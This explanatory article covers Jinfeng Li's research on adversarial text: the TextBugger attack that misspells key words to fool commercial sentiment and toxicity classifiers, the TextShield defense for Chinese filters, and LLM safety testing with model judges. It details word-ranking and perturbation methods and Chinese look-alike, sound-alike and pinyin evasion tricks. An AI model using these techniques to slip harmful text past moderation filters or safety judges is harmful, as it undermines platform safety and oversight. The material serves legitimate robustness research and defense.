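# Jinfeng Li on adversarial text attacks and LLM safety evaluation at Alibaba

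## Jinfeng Li's career and the basics of attacks on text classifiers

Jinfeng Li (李进锋) is a security researcher at Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. He works on the safety testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and on adversarial text, which is text altered slightly so that a machine misclassifies it but a human reads it as before. In *TEXTBUGGER* (2018), Li, Ji and colleagues showed that small changes to a text can make commercial classifiers mislabel it. In *TextShield* (2020), Li, Du and colleagues made filters for toxic Chinese text more resistant to such changes. Li later helped build an automated safety test for language models, which Yuan and colleagues presented in *S-EVAL* (2024).

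### From Zhejiang University to Alibaba

Li, born in 1994, received a bachelor's degree in software engineering from Wuhan University of Technology in 2017. He then entered a master's program in computer science at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. These details come from the author notes in a 2019 Chinese-language survey by Ji, Li and colleagues, *A Survey on Techniques, Applications and Security of Machine Learning Interpretability*. Several researchers publish as Jinfeng Li, but the survey confirms his Chinese name and lists the same university email address for him as the TextBugger paper.

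Li was affiliated only with Zhejiang University when he presented TextBugger at a security conference in San Diego in February 2019. TextShield (August 2020) lists him under both Zhejiang University and Alibaba Group, and S-Eval lists him under Alibaba only. He was still at Alibaba in January 2026, as corresponding author of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail model that screens users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies.

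Zhejiang University and Alibaba had ties before Li moved between them. Shouling Ji, a professor at the university and the corresponding author of TextBugger, also held a post at the Alibaba-Zhejiang University Joint Research Institute of Frontier Technologies, and he listed both affiliations again on TextShield. Ji supervised the doctorate of Tianyu Du, another regular co-author, who had spent a year as a research intern at Alibaba from March 2017. S-Eval has seven authors from the university and five from the company, but Ji is not among them.

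TextBugger was largely a university team's attack on companies' products. By the time of S-Eval, Li worked for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen language models and so has a stake in how safety tests rank models. That is a reason to look closely at how S-Eval assigns its scores, though it is not evidence of bias.

Li is first author of TextBugger, co-first author of TextShield with Du, and second author of S-Eval after Xiaohan Yuan. He also had smaller parts in two projects that Du led. SirenAttack (2020) generates adversarial audio, which is sound altered to make systems that process speech or other sounds make mistakes. Cert-RNN (2021) certifies the robustness of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, by proving that no change to the input within a stated range can alter the output. Li appears to have published no homepage, interview or signed essay that sets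 out his views on AI risk.

### From words to confidence scores

A text classifier assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review positive or negative, or a comment toxic or non-toxic, where "toxic" covers abusive, pornographic or otherwise harmful text. The classifier works by arithmetic, so it first has to turn words into numbers.

In the kind of system that TextBugger attacked, this starts with splitting an English sentence at its spaces. The program then looks up each word in a dictionary to find its word embedding, a vector that is typically a list of some hundreds of numbers. An embedding model learns these vectors from large amounts of text and tends to place words near each other if they appear in similar contexts, so closeness is only a rough guide to meaning. "Worst" and "better" occur in much the same sentences, and Li and colleagues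 point out that in some embedding models, such as word2vec, one can be the nearest neighbour of the other.

A neural network then combines the vectors into one raw score for each class. The softmax function converts these scores into confidence values between 0 and 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a comment gets a raw score of 2 for "toxic" and 0 for "non-toxic". The two powers are 7.39 and 1, so the confidence in "toxic" is 7.39 divided by 8.39, or 88%. The class with the highest confidence becomes the label, and commercial services often return the confidence values with it. ParallelDots, a company whose service TextBugger examined, returns three values for sentiment (positive, neutral, negative) and two for abuse, and each set adds up to 1.

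The weak point is the dictionary's limited size. The English alphabet allows about eight billion seven-letter strings, and the dictionary holds only a tiny fraction of them. The program represents every missing string with the same "unknown" vector. If someone types "folish" for "foolish", a person can still read it easily, but the program uses nothing it had learned about "foolish" and treats the word the same way as rare surnames and random keystrokes.

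If one insult in the invented comment accounted for most of the toxic score, misspelling it could lower the raw score from 2 to −0.5 and the confidence in "toxic" from 88% to 38%. The label would change to "not toxic", although the comment would be just as insulting.

How well this works depends on the model's design. Large language models split an unfamiliar word into shorter fragments that they have vectors for, so a typo does not erase the word in the same way. It still changes the fragments, and therefore the vectors the model uses.

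### White-box and black-box access

An attacker who wants to make few changes needs to know which words most affect the classifier's decision. How they find out depends on their access to the model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. Assuming such knowledge goes back to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Few companies disclose these details, but Li and colleagues value the white-box setting because it exposes a model's worst case. In practice, the attacker can use this knowledge to compute the gradient for each word, which measures how fast the confidence in the correct class would change if the word's vector moved a little. Words with steep gradients are good ones to alter.

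A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Anyone who rents a classifier over the internet is in this position, with no access to its architecture, parameters or training data. The attacker can't compute gradients but can use a cruder substitute, which is to delete one word, send the text again and see how far the confidence drops. Testing every word in a 200-word review this way takes 201 queries, including one for the original. Providers limit free use, so an attack that needs thousands of queries may be possible in principle but too expensive to be worthwhile.

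In their interpretability survey, Ji, Li and their Zhejiang colleagues describe both calculations as forms of sensitivity analysis, which explains a model's decision by measuring how much each part of the input affects it. The ranking that helps a user understand why a filter blocked a comment would also help an attacker choose which word to misspell.

The threat model in TextBugger allows for black-box attackers who receive confidence scores and for those who receive only the predicted label. An attacker who sees the scores can tell that an edit lowering "toxic" from 92% to 80% helped, and can build on it, but the same edit seems to do nothing when only the label is visible. A high success rate against a service that returns scores therefore may not carry over to one that returns only labels.

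### Why text is harder to attack than images

Research on adversarial examples began mostly with images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 brightness values. An attacker who knows the classifier's gradient can change each value slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The effects of these changes add up inside the network, but the photograph looks the same.

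Text does not allow this. The *TextBugger* slides by Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) give three reasons: text is discrete, readers usually notice even small changes, and replacing one word can overturn the meaning of a sentence. "Discrete" here means that there are no intermediate values between words. The gradient may indicate that the vector for "terrible" should move slightly in some direction, but the resulting vector almost certainly matches no word, so the attacker cannot type it. The same obstacle affects activation maximisation, a technique that searches for the input to which a given part of a network responds most strongly. In their survey, Ji and colleagues note that it works on continuous data and cannot be applied directly to text.

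However, discreteness also helps the attacker. Changing one letter in a word looks minor on the screen, but it can replace the word's whole vector with the one for "unknown", a far bigger change than any invisible edit to a single pixel could produce. Finding the right edit is difficult because the attacker has to try candidates one by one instead of following a gradient.

Readers will see changes to a text, so attacks on text require only that the altered document stay similar to the original. TextBugger defines this formally. Given a classifier F and a document x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for an altered document x′ such that F(x′) ≠ y and S(x, x′) ≥ ε. The first condition means that the classifier now assigns the wrong label. In the second, S measures how similar the two documents are, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Each change to a word or character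 is called a perturbation, or a "bug" in the TextBugger and TextShield papers.

The first condition is easy to check, but the second depends on the choice of S, because no formula measures exactly what a reader takes from a text. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in a long review barely changes many similarity scores. So an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong label, means little without knowing how similar the altered texts were to the originals, and preferably whether human readers still understood them as before.

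### Testing a system that answers in sentences

It is clear when a classifier gives the wrong label, because the test set comes with correct labels and a line of code can compare them with the classifier's output, which is one of a few possible words. A language model can return any text, so there is no answer key to check it against. A model asked how to get into a locked car may refuse, give a locksmith's number, explain the method in general terms or supply full instructions, and each of these responses can take thousands of forms.

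Some safety tests avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. Yuan and colleagues object that people do not use chatbots this way and that the format limits the harm that can appear in an answer. This is a good objection, because a model could pick the safe option from a list and still write something dangerous when asked an open question.

The alternative is to let the model answer freely and have something else judge the response. Yuan and colleagues write the judge as a function J, which takes a prompt p and the model's response r and returns 0 if the response is harmful and 1 if it is safe. People can do this, but slowly, and S-Eval involved sending more than 500,000 queries to the tested models, so Yuan and colleagues used a second language model as the judge. This judge is a text classifier because it sorts texts into two classes, and like any classifier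 it makes mistakes.

The judge's mistakes distort the measured rate of harmful answers. Suppose a model answers 10% of prompts harmfully, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers but also flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured rate will be 13.5% (9% from harmful answers and 4.5% from safe ones), which overstates the true rate by about a third. When harmful answers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

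People also disagree about where harm begins. *YuFeng-XGuard* pooled training data from many public safety datasets and relabelled all of it under one set of definitions. Some samples changed from safe to unsafe, or the reverse, and some of these conflicting samples were filtered out. This filtering affected about 10% of the data.

The attacks also change. A jailbreak is a prompt rewritten so that a language model answers a request it would normally refuse. The person who writes it is usually the person who wants the answer, so the new text doesn't have to read the same way to a third party, and the similarity condition in the definition above no longer applies. The rewritten prompt may be in another language or in cipher, but it must keep the purpose of the request. The judge again has to decide whether the answer serves that purpose.

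## TextBugger: small text changes that fool commercial classifiers

TextBugger is a program that alters a few words in a document until a classifier mislabels it. In 2018 Li and colleagues ran it against ten sentiment services and models and five toxicity filters, and it fooled each of them in more than half of its attempts.

For the similarity condition in the definition above, the team set the floor ε at 0.8. To measure S, they used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a passage into one long vector, and took the cosine of the angle between the vectors p and q of the original and altered texts:

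S(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ × ‖q‖)

The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The minimum of 0.8 was a compromise, since a higher minimum keeps the altered text closer to the original but lets fewer attacks succeed.

### How the attack picks and alters words

In the white-box version, the attacker ranks each word i by the gradient ∂F_y(x)/∂x_i, where F_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in the correct class y. This is fast enough to produce hundreds of altered texts a second.

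The black-box version narrows the search in two stages. It first sends each sentence to the classifier separately, drops the sentences whose own label differs from the document's, and sorts the rest by confidence. Li and colleagues reasoned that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. Within the top sentence, the program then scores each word by the drop in confidence when it deletes that word:

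C_j = F_y(w₁, …, w_m) − F_y(w₁, …, w_{j−1}, w_{j+1}, …, w_m)

Both versions alter the highest-scoring words first, and they have five ways to do it:

- **Insert** puts a space inside a word, as in "wea k". The rule limits this to words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones. (The paper's own illustration, "f oolish", breaks the rule.)
- **Delete** removes a letter other than the first or last: "folish".
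- **Swap** exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word of more than four letters: "fooilsh".
- **Substitute-C** replaces a character with a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard: "fo0lish".
- **Substitute-W** replaces the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public set of word vectors: "silly" for "foolish".

The program tries one candidate of each type and keeps the one that most lowers the confidence in the correct label. If the label has changed, it stops. Otherwise it goes on to the next word, and the attack fails if the similarity falls to 0.8. This search is greedy, meaning it takes the best edit at each step and never undoes one.

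Suppose a classifier calls the review "We saw it on Sunday. The plot was awful and the acting weak" negative with 95% confidence (the review and all values here are invented). When the program sends each sentence to the classifier separately, the first gets 40% for "negative", so the program ignores it, and the second gets 97%. Deleting "awful" lowers the confidence for the whole review to 64%, which gives the word a score of 0.31. Deleting "weak" lowers it to 81%, for a score of 0.14, and no other word scores above 0.03.

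The program therefore starts with "awful". The candidates bring the confidence to 62% ("aw ful"), 66% ("awfl"), 65% ("awufl"), 58% ("awfu1") and 94% ("terrible"), so it keeps "awfu1", which gives the lowest. The label is still negative, and the similarity is 0.93. "Weak" is too short for a swap, so it has only four candidates. Of these, the program keeps "wea k", which lowers the confidence to 37%. The classifier now labels the review positive, and the similarity is 0.88. The attack took 20 queries: one for the review, two for its sentences, eight for the words in the second sentence and nine for the candidates.

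### Results against services in 2018

For sentiment, Li and colleagues used IMDB film reviews, averaging 216 words, and Rotten Tomatoes snippets, averaging 32. For toxicity, they used Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled for a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Their black-box baseline was DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues had described earlier in 2018 in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. DeepWordBug also ranks words by their effect on the classifier, but it misspells them at random without comparing candidate changes.

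The table gives a selection of the results, with IMDB reviews for sentiment and Kaggle comments for toxicity.

| Service | Task | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger | Seconds per text (TextBugger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | Sentiment | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 4.61 |
| Microsoft Azure | Sentiment | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% | 23.01 |
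| IBM Watson | Sentiment | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99.28 |
| Google Cloud | Sentiment | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33.47 |
| Mashape | Sentiment | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% | 117.13 |
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 102.71 |
| ParallelDots | Toxicity | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 23.20 |
| Aylien | Toxicity | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 37.06 |

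The 1.2% figure for Amazon's service amounts to two or three words in an average review. In one case, the misspellings "Unf0rtunately", "terrib1e" and "wea k" changed a review's classification from 100% negative to 89% positive.

The toxicity filters resisted the attacks better, with attack success rates between 58.2% and 82.1%. The team itself trained two of the five, IBM's Natural Language Classifier and Facebook's fastText, on the Kaggle comments, so only three of the results concern a filter that a website could have bought ready-made.

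The white-box attack succeeded 95.2% of the time on IMDB against a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, and changed 4.9% of the words. Two methods adapted from image attacks succeeded 41.1% and 30.0% of the time against the same model. Altering a random 10% of the words worked only 2.7% of the time, which shows that success depends mostly on which words the attack changes.

The best edit varied by service. Inserting a space was the most common choice against Azure and Amazon, and swapping in lookalike characters was the most common against Watson and fastText. This is a little surprising, because Gao and colleagues had found that the type of misspelling hardly mattered against their word-based model, which treated every unfamiliar string as the same "unknown" word. The commercial services probably did not all handle misspellings this way.

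Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version.

The team also tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker gets around query limits by developing the altered texts against their own model and sending only the finished texts to the service. These worked much less often. Texts made against the team's own models fooled the sentiment services and fastText in 14.5% to 31.4% of cases on IMDB, and the toxicity filters in 23.1% to 54.3%. The highest figure was for ParallelDots, which mislabelled 27.6% of the comments before they were altered. The team does not say whether it excluded such comments from the count, so some of the apparent transfer may be ordinary error.

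To test whether people still understood the altered texts, the team had 297 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk label 500 original texts and 500 altered ones that had all fooled their target classifiers. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They also marked anything that looked wrong, and spotted 30.1% of the planted changes and 38.0% of the mistakes that were already there. The similar accuracy on both sets is good evidence that the sentiment or toxicity survived, but weaker evidence that the meaning did, because a reader can correctly call a review negative even if an edit has changed what it criticises.

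### How far the comparisons hold

TextBugger changed 1.2% of words on Amazon's service and DeepWordBug changed 10%, but the two percentages measure different things. TextBugger stops as soon as it succeeds. DeepWordBug, as Gao and colleagues published it, keeps altering words until it reaches a fixed limit and never checks whether the label has changed, so its share is 10% for every service in the paper. It might have fooled Amazon's service with its third edit and then made nineteen more.

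The gap in success rates is more convincing, since DeepWordBug usually made more edits and still failed more often. But TextBugger's only limit on edits was the similarity floor, and it changed 32.0% of the words on average against Aylien's toxicity filter. The paper gives no sample size for the individual services, so it is hard to know how far to trust a rate of exactly 100%.

Li and colleagues also claim that the attack's computation is "sub-linear to the text length", meaning that it grows more slowly than the text. But the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to length, because each sentence needs a query and a review twice as long has roughly twice as many sentences. Scoring sentences first does save many queries. If an average IMDB review has eleven sentences, scoring every word takes 216 queries, while TextBugger needs eleven for the sentences, about twenty for the words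 in the first sentence it attacks, and up to five for each word it alters. In the team's timings, attacks on Azure and Google Cloud took longer as the reviews got longer, while the time for Watson levelled off after about 60 words.

### Spell-checking and adversarial training

The team first tried to defend against TextBugger by running the altered texts through Microsoft's context-aware spell checker before classifying them. This cut the attack's success rate from 60.1% to 35.6% on Perspective, and from 100% to 20.8% on Amazon's service with IMDB reviews. The checker reversed fewer than 10% of the whole-word substitutions, since the new words are usually spelled correctly. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by using more of these substitutions.

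The second defense was adversarial training, which means adding altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. With 2,000 such texts, the attack's success rate against one toxicity model fell from 94.8% to 11.0%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary comments rose slightly, from 90.7% to 92.3%. However, one of the IMDB models lost about four points of accuracy. The method also needs examples of the attack, which real attackers seldom publish.

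Another problem with the 11.0% figure, which is the share of altered texts that the retrained model got wrong, is that the paper does not describe a new attack on that model. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran this harder test in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, using attacks that swap in synonyms. They retrained BERT, a language model then widely used for classification, on altered film reviews, attacked it again, and found no significant change in its robustness. Synonym swaps are a different kind of edit from typos, but the result is a reason not to read 11.0% as the success rate of a new attack on the retrained model.

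### Later versions and re-evaluations

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) made TextBugger easy to rerun by releasing *TextAttack*, an open-source library with versions of 16 published attacks. The library builds each attack from a goal, a set of constraints, a list of alterations and a search method. Its version of TextBugger keeps the five kinds of edit and the 0.8 floor, but the code differs from the original attack. It skips the sentence step and ranks words across the whole text, which takes more queries on long documents. It also leaves very common words such as "the" unchanged, drops the length limits on inserting spaces and swapping letters, and uses lookalike characters but no keyboard neighbours. A success rate reported for "TextBugger" in a later paper may therefore come from a somewhat different attack.

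Researchers also began to ask whether altered texts kept their meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that two synonym attacks had preserved the meaning. The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 that stood for "agree". When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.98 for sentences and 0.9 for words, and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%.

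They did not test TextBugger, and they accept that a misspelling preserves meaning as long as readers can correct it. Their criticism applies mainly to TextBugger's whole-word substitutions, which were among its least-used edits. The TextBugger paper describes GloVe neighbours as "guaranteed to be semantically similar", but GloVe, like word2vec, can place words with opposite meanings close together.

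Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested TextBugger directly in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of altered texts for evaluating language models. The test was not fully independent, because Bo Li co-authored both papers. The team's version of the attack, which used only character edits, succeeded 88.08% of the time on short film-review sentences, but only 8.85% of the time after the researchers filtered the results. To pass the filter, an altered text had to fool two further models and change no more than 15% of the words. At least four of five human annotators then had to give it the same label as the original.

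Across all the attacks, the automatic tests for transfer and word changes removed some 60–80% of the altered texts before any annotator saw them. It therefore doesn't follow that nine in ten had become unreadable or changed their meaning, although the paper's abstract says roughly that about attacks in general. Wang and colleagues judged TextBugger the "most effective and valid" attack they tried, but in their own table it had the highest filtered success rate on only three of the five tasks.

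More recent success rates against commercial services are lower than those of 2018, but they come from a stricter test. *SEP-Attack* (2026) limited TextBugger to 100 queries per text and reported success rates of 17.5% on Google Cloud and 56.5% on Alibaba Cloud, the service of Li's later employer, using 100 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. An attack that scores every word would reach that limit less than halfway through an average IMDB review. The query limit and the different reviews may therefore explain as much of the drop from 70.1% on Google Cloud as any repair to the service. A long-run comparison on Perspective is no longer possible because Google has announced the end of the service, a closure discussed in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026).

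Large language models cope with far heavier changes to a text than TextBugger makes, but some cope much better than others. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every visible one in a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. Larger models in the same family did better. But *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 models on realistic typing errors and found noticeable losses in both small and large ones. Unlike TextBugger, neither experiment searched for the words that would do the most damage if changed.

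People do search moderation systems for weak points, and progress in defending against them looks modest. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of how well detectors catch hate speech written by language models, including text altered to evade them. OpenAI's newer moderation model was only slightly more robust to the altered text than its predecessor.

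## TextShield: defending Chinese toxic-content filters

TextShield is a defense for classifiers that detect abuse and pornography in Chinese text. It repairs altered text before classification and also gives the classifier information about how each character looks and sounds. In tests by Li and colleagues, it cut the success rate of a Chinese version of TextBugger against one abuse filter from 86.0% to 21.9%.

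### Why English defenses carry over badly

A spell checker can catch "folish" because it is not an English word, but a disguised Chinese word can be made entirely of valid characters. For example, a user who wants to advertise gambling, 赌博 (dǔbó), might type 堵搏 instead. The new characters mean "block" and "fight", and each is an ordinary character with its own vector, so a program that checks characters one at a time won't detect the substitution. The mistake is visible only at the level of the word, and Chinese is written without spaces between words. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) gives much the same reason why English methods for uncovering disguised abuse do not transfer directly.

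Adversarial training is also harder in Chinese. The language has more than 50,000 characters, and users can alter them by shape or by sound, so any set of examples covers only a small part of the possible variants. In 2020, no program could attack Chinese classifiers automatically, so examples had to be collected by hand, which was slow.

Li and colleagues therefore adapted TextBugger, keeping its search for the most important words but replacing its five edits with six that users of Chinese platforms were already making. The table shows all six applied to 赌博. The look-alike version is the team's example, and the others follow the team's rules.

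| What it exploits | Perturbation | 赌博 becomes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Look-alike | 堵搏 | Similar characters replace both originals |
| Shape | Splitting | 贝者博 | The first character comes apart into its two halves |
| Two scripts | Traditional form | 賭博 | The first character takes its traditional form |
| Sound | Sound-alike | 笃博 | 笃 ("sincere") is also read dǔ |
| Sound | Pinyin | du bo | Roman letters replace the characters, sometimes with a typo added |
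| Word boundaries | Insertion | 赌t博 | A stray character interrupts the word |

The groups overlap because many Chinese characters contain a part that hints at their pronunciation. For example, 堵搏 looks like 赌博 and sounds the same.

More than 98% of the altered texts the team collected from real users fit one of the six types. Insertion and pinyin were the most common. Traditional characters were rare, probably because platforms can easily convert them to simplified ones before classification.

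### From altered text to a label

The first step treats altered Chinese as a foreign language. A neural translation model, the corrector, reads the altered text x_adv and looks for the most probable original:

x* = argmax p(x | x_adv), where p(x | x_adv) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}, x_adv)

The product means that the corrector writes one character at a time, choosing each based on the input and the characters already written. Given 远离堵搏 ("keep away from" followed by the two wrong characters), it should copy the first two characters and then give 赌 a higher probability than 堵. An attention mechanism lets each output character depend mainly on the relevant part of the input. Most characters need no repair, so the network includes a shortcut that makes copying easy.

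For each task, the team trained the corrector on 2 million pairs of original and altered sentences, using its adapted attack to produce the altered versions. Half of the originals came from short film reviews on the Chinese site Douban and half from the team's collections of toxic and normal comments.

In the second step, every character of the corrected text gets three vectors of 128 numbers each:

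- **Meaning:** this is an ordinary embedding, but for single characters instead of words.
- **Shape:** the program draws the character as an image of 24 by 24 pixels, and a small image-recognition network turns the picture into a vector. Look-alikes should therefore get similar vectors.
- **Sound:** the program converts the character to pinyin and learns a vector for that syllable. 色 (as in 色情, "porn") and its sound-alike 涩 are both "se", so they share one vector.

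The third step is fusion. Early fusion joins the three vectors end to end and feeds them into one network. Intermediate fusion first sends each vector through its own network and then joins the results, which takes more parameters but can capture more complicated relations. Finally, a softmax turns the fused information into confidence values for "toxic" and "normal".

Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a comment that calls an author an idiot and his novel rubbish that nobody wants to read. A classifier without the defense labelled it toxic with 98.3% confidence. The attack changed one character in "idiot" (智障 to 智樟) and one in "rubbish" (垃圾 to 垃极), and inserted a "t" into "nobody". The classifier then labelled the comment normal with 71.3% confidence.

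The corrector restored "idiot" and removed the "t" but missed "rubbish". These two corrections alone brought the confidence in "toxic" back to 74.2%, and adding the shape and sound vectors raised it to 98.2%. The vectors are well suited to catching the missed character, 极, because it looks like 圾 and sounds almost the same.

### Results on users' texts and generated attacks

For each task, the team collected 40,000 public comments from platforms such as the social network Weibo and the shopping site Taobao. GreenNet, Alibaba's moderation service, labelled the comments first, and native speakers then relabelled them. The team kept 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal comments that contained no altered words. It also set aside 2,000 toxic comments per task that users had disguised.

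The team tested two common classifier designs. TextCNN detects informative sequences of two to four characters, while BiLSTM processes the text in both directions. The table shows TextCNN's results on abuse detection, with intermediate fusion where applicable. Pycorrector is an open-source spelling corrector, and TextCorrector is a commercial one from Baidu.

| Defense | Accuracy on ordinary comments | Accuracy on users' disguised comments (at most one change) | Transfer attack success | Adaptive attack success |
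|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.8% | 100% (by design) | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector | 84% | 49.1% | 74.9% | 83.0% |
| TextCorrector | 85% | 49.8% | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Shape and sound vectors only | 87% | 71.4% | 37.1% | 62.2% |
| Corrector only | 87% | 85.7% | 21.9% | 37.5% |
| Full TextShield | 88% | 92.2% | 8.8% | 21.9% |

The full defense did almost as well on comments with more than three changes, at 90.4%. BiLSTM started lower, at 35.0% on abusive comments with at most one change, and rose to about 90%. The ordinary spelling correctors barely helped and sometimes changed a plainly written toxic word into something harmless.

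In the transfer attack, the team sent the defended classifiers 1,000 texts that had fooled the undefended one. The adaptive attack was harder to withstand because the program queried the classifier and its defense as one system and chose its edits accordingly. It could change at most four words and had to keep the similarity score at 0.75 or above. Against the full defense, it succeeded two and a half times as often as the transfer attack, so the transfer figure alone would have made TextShield look much safer than it was.

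Successful adaptive attacks on the defended TextCNN needed slightly fewer queries than attacks on the undefended one (62.7 against 65.8). The team links this odd result to text length, since the successful attacks tended to involve longer comments, which the classifiers handled less well.

Li and colleagues also ran the attack against four commercial moderation services, whose providers all said their services could handle look-alike and sound-alike characters.

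| Service | Abuse: accuracy before attack | Abuse: attack success | Porn: accuracy before attack | Porn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba GreenNet | 77.8% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 76.3% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Huawei Moderation | 70.4% | 88.8% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Netease Yidun | 80.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| TextShield (TextCNN, intermediate fusion) | 88.0% | 21.9% | 89.0% | 23.6% |

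TextShield has an advantage in the accuracy columns because its classifier was trained on comments collected in the same way as the test comments, while the commercial filters were not. That advantage doesn't explain the attack columns as easily, because the team's undefended classifiers had it too and the attack still fooled them 84% to 89% of the time, about as often as it fooled the commercial filters.

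The method also worked in English. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, using only features for meaning and shape, it cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 88.0% to 26.5% for TextCNN and from 78.2% to 28.5% for BiLSTM, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Retraining, familiar attacks and false alarms

Li and colleagues describe TextShield as suitable for any Chinese classifier "without requiring re-training". This is true of the corrector, which an operator can put in front of an existing filter, but the network that produces the shape vectors and the networks used for fusion learn their parameters together with the classifier. A company that added only the corrector would get the 37.5% in the table, not the 21.9%, and for BiLSTM on pornography the figure was 54.8%. The claim makes more sense as a contrast with adversarial training, because only TextShield's corrector, not its classifier,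 needs to learn from altered texts.

A more serious concern is that the corrector was trained on the same six perturbations that the attack then used. The training and test texts may also overlap. A million of the training pairs for each task came from the toxic and normal comments, with dozens of altered copies per comment. Li and colleagues do not say that they left out the comments later used to test the classifier. If they kept those comments in, the corrector had already been trained on the correct originals of many texts in the adaptive attack.

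The corrector also worked on comments that users had disguised themselves, though less well than on those altered by a program. Word error rate is the number of word edits needed to restore the original, divided by the original's length. For abusive comments, the corrector lowered this rate from 0.198 to 0.051 on generated alterations, a reduction of about 74%, and from 0.292 to 0.122 on users' own alterations, a reduction of 58%. For users' alterations of pornographic comments, the reduction was only 42%. The corrector repaired fewer than 20% of the sound-alikes in the abusive comments, but classification stayed accurate because repairing one or two words is often enough.

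Neither test covers attackers who invent new tricks. Even within the six types, slightly altered pinyin, such as pinyin with a dot in the middle ("zhi zha.ng" for "idiot") or a capital letter, remained difficult. The classifier works character by character, so it processes a word typed in Roman letters as a string of separate letters. The team left white-box attacks for future work. An attacker with access to the whole system's gradients might do considerably better than 21.9%.

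The disguised comments from real users were also all toxic, so a filter that treated every odd character as a sign of abuse would have scored well on them. Good accuracy on ordinary comments doesn't show that TextShield avoids this mistake, because the team had removed altered words from those comments. Plenty of harmless Chinese posts contain pinyin, puns and substituted characters.

Later work with language models suggests that this gap matters. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on just ten altered examples. Its detection rate for toxic text with split characters rose from 59.0% to 98.1%, but the share of non-toxic text it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%. Native speakers who checked the model's explanations found that it often gave the right label but misread the disguised word. TextShield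 has a different design and may not have this fault, but its tests could easily have missed it.

### GreenNet, AdvGraph and newer language models

In 2020 Li and colleagues wrote that they were integrating TextShield into GreenNet. There appears to be no public confirmation that Alibaba finished the integration. Alibaba Cloud's *Use Content Moderation 2.0 to identify text risks* refers to "advanced models to counter content variations", which could describe TextShield but also many other methods. The extra parameters would have made a deployed system somewhat slower or more expensive, a trade-off the team considered acceptable for security.

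Li then worked on a second defense for Chinese, AdvGraph, and was first author of the conference paper, again with Du and Ji among his co-authors. *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du et al., 2021) puts knowledge about adversarial changes into the vectors that represent meaning, whereas TextShield kept shape and sound in separate vectors.

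Large language models still miss many altered toxic sentences. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on toxic sentences altered in eight ways, including some outside TextShield's six types, such as emoji and shuffled characters. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o caught 81.3% of the unaltered toxic sentences but only 49.0% of those with sound-alikes. Alibaba's Qwen-turbo held up best, at 90.6% and 68.1%. Traditional characters caused little trouble, and several models caught more of the sentences written in them than of the originals.

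Newer models also change their decisions when characters look unusual. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the same texts with and without altered characters. Some alterations split a character into its parts, and others built it from foreign symbols, such as the Japanese letters カロ for 加 ("add"). People shown the altered characters without context identified 99% of them. With the altered characters, the rate at which models missed harmful texts rose by 6.1 percentage points, and their false-alarm rate rose by 4.7 points.

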